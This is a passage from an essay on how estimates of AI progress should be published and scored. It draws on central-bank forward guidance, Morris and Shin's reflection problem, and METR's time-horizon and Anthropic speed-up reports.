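### No year in the headline

The evidence against putting a calendar date in a title is fairly strong. "2024" crowded out everything else the Reserve Bank of Australia said, and *AI 2027* will probably be judged by the year in its title, whatever its authors' medians were. But a title with a date gets more attention than one like "Time horizons, first quarter". Leaving dates out altogether wouldn't work either, since British journalists turned an unemployment threshold into a date within hours. The publisher can put several years in a table inside the report, each with a probability, so that a reporter looking for a date finds the odds next to it.

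Put together, an estimate issued in February 2026 might have opened like this, with invented probabilities:

> If no leading company stops training its best models for two months or more, and chips stay available, the best public model a year from now will probably have a time horizon 2.6 to 20 times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's. Our central estimate is 7 times, or about 86 hours. The range is wide mostly because we don't know whether the fast growth since 2024 will last. We put the chance of a training halt of two months or more at 20%. The same method, used with the trend since 2019, was too low by a factor of three last year. Our next estimate comes out in May.

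Most news stories would keep at most the first sentence. It includes the condition and the range, so a reporter would have to edit the sentence to remove them. Adrian recommends similar layers for central banks, with a short public message on top, more data for professionals below it, and the models and assumptions at the bottom.

### When the estimate changes the outcome

A central bank publishes partly to change what people do, whereas METR and the forecasters mostly want to describe what is happening. Yet their readers include people who can speed AI up or slow it down. An estimate that AI research has doubled its pace may lead investors to put more money into computing power, or a rival company to cut its safety testing to keep up. Either response would help make the estimate come true. The estimate may also lead companies or governments to pause, which would make it look wrong.

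Nobody has measured these effects for an AI estimate. Amodei's call for a slower pace can't be an effect of the report, because he published the call in September, while METR's researchers were still at Anthropic.

Economists have studied a neighbouring problem, in which an institution learns from people who are busy watching the institution. Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, call it the reflection problem, after Paul Samuelson's comparison with a monkey that sees itself in a mirror for the first time and reacts to its own reflection. In their model, each investor has some private information about the economy and also hears the conventional wisdom. The central bank sets its rate by combining the average view of investors with information of its own. Investors want above all to guess the bank's rate correctly. The weight they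 give their private information is:

- ξ = β(1 − wλ) / (α + β(1 − wλ))

Here β is the precision of the private information, α the precision of the conventional wisdom, w how much investors care about matching the bank, and λ how much the bank relies on investors. In the paper's example, β = 2 and both α and w equal 1. If the bank ignores investors (λ = 0), they give their own information a weight of two thirds. If the bank relies on them entirely (λ = 1), that weight falls to zero, so everyone repeats the conventional wisdom and the bank learns nothing from them. The bank does best by committing to λ = 0.63, which leaves investors' weight on their own information at 0.42. Without a commitment, it ends up relying on them more (λ = 0.71), and they reveal less of their own information.

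*Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) warns that the better a central bank is at steering expectations, the more market prices reflect its own opinion. There is some evidence for this from bond markets. *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) found that forward guidance in several countries generally made government bond yields respond less to economic news, but guidance tied to a date in the near future made them respond more. The paper explains the stronger response with a model in which investors learn from market signals, and more precise public information makes those signals less informative.

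Published estimates of AI acceleration can influence one another, so four estimates that agree might rest on one piece of evidence. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmarks to judge GPT-5.6 Sol when its own test failed. AI Futures put METR's November figure into its model within five days. METR also asked Anthropic's staff how much more productive AI made them, and The Indian Express reports an average answer of about 12 times for users of the best internal model. If METR asks again next year, the staff will have read that METR thinks AI has doubled the company's pace, which could influence their answers. A survey of forecasters would have the same problem.

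The model fits AI only loosely, because bond traders lose money when they misjudge the central bank, while nobody pays forecasters to match METR's next number. Still, the remedy takes little effort. The publisher can collect surveys and outside forecasts before it releases its own figure, and say which of its inputs already reflect an earlier release.

Morris and Shin connect their result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. That may be the bigger problem for AI. If a measured speed-up of 2 obliges a company to take expensive precautions, the company has a reason to prefer the method that gives 1.9. Nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic did this. But a publisher should commit to its method before it sees the result, and an outsider should do the calculation when money depends on the answer.

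### Scoring a forecast when its condition fails

OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 make it hard to score any forecast of AI progress made on the condition that no company paused. Voiding such forecasts would be fair to the forecasters, but some condition fails nearly every year, so almost none would be left to score. Evaluators of the Bank of England's fan charts counted every outcome for this reason. But counting every outcome penalizes forecasters for a pause that their forecasts explicitly did not cover.

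The publisher can avoid most of the argument by saying in advance how large a pause has to be before the forecast no longer applies. In the worked example, a two-week pause that stopped all progress would lower the middle scenario from 83 hours to 77, which is well inside its range, so the forecast should stand. OpenAI's pause probably had a smaller effect, since work on other models can use the computing power that a pause frees. If every company stopped for six months, the middle scenario would fall to about 32 hours, and the original forecast would no longer apply.

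When a pause passes the limit, the forecaster can rerun the old forecast with the actual pause in it, which is how Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to separate bad assumptions from bad judgement. If the rerun gives 32 hours and the outcome is 30, the forecaster understood AI progress well but didn't foresee the pause. If the outcome is 10, the forecaster also misjudged AI progress. The rerun needs an estimate of how much a pause slows progress. Forecasters will be tempted to choose one that makes their forecast look good, so they should write the estimate down beforehand too.

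The stated chance of a pause gets its own score whether or not a pause happens. If one does, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance gets some credit, and one who gave it 2% gets very little.

A forecast can also become impossible to score if models exceed what the test can measure. METR's reading for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which would fit the slow, middle and fast scenarios equally well. The publisher should therefore name a second measure at the start. Naam prefers company data on real work, and notes that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. Such figures would remain useful after models reach a benchmark's limit, but only the company can produce them, and Naam complains that Anthropic releases far less than OpenAI.

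### Publishing less, or publishing more

Warsh argues that officials should say less because they shouldn't preview decisions and tend to cling to forecasts once they have published them. Adrian cites work by Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, suggesting that when a central bank says a great deal, investors put more effort into decoding its statements and less into studying the economy. Adrian and Shin also argue that guidance can encourage risky borrowing by making markets too calm. Fair Observer traces the wider disagreement to two schools of economics. New Keynesians treat expectations as a tool the central bank can use, while the Chicago School sees markets as bringing together scattered information, a process that a central bank may disturb by saying too much.

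Some of this applies to AI. In January, one of the time horizon's main authors at METR wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. Publishing fewer headline numbers might lead some of those people to look at the evidence. Warsh's worry about clinging to published forecasts also applies to a forecaster who is known for predicting a particular date.

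AI companies have an argument for withholding details that central banks don't. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the heavy redactions in METR's report in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Commercial and safety motives both favour redaction here, so outsiders will struggle to know how much weight to give the safety motive. But the danger he describes is real enough, because if rivals copied whatever made Anthropic faster, publishing the estimate would have added to the acceleration it measured.

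The case for publishing more is that AI companies hold information outsiders can't get. The Chicago argument depends on investors being able to look up inflation and employment when the Fed says nothing. Even with that data, forecasters responded to Warsh's silence by relying more on the dot plot. Outsiders can't look up the scores of unreleased models, where METR found most of the acceleration. If independent monitors stopped publishing, the public would have to rely mainly on what the companies chose to announce.

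Cecchetti and Schoenholtz's advice in Money and Banking falls between the two positions. They want the Fed to list the plausible paths for AI, name in advance the evidence that would distinguish them, and report on that evidence on a schedule. They advise against forecasting how big AI will be because they think nobody can do that credibly. Their suggested indicators include the share of working hours in which people use AI and AI's share of electricity use, both of which differ sharply between the slow and rapid scenarios. This seems the better model for AI acceleration too. A monitor that followed it would publish fewer single numbers and far more of the scenarios and evidence behind them.

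Anthropic could publish the redacted evidence after a delay, as the Fed does with the forecasts behind its dots. The Fed waits five years, but methods for speeding up AI research presumably become outdated sooner, perhaps in one or two years, so the delay could be shorter. Anthropic could agree on a date with METR before the next assessment starts. Outsiders would see the evidence too late to act on that estimate, but they could use it to judge whether to trust the next one.
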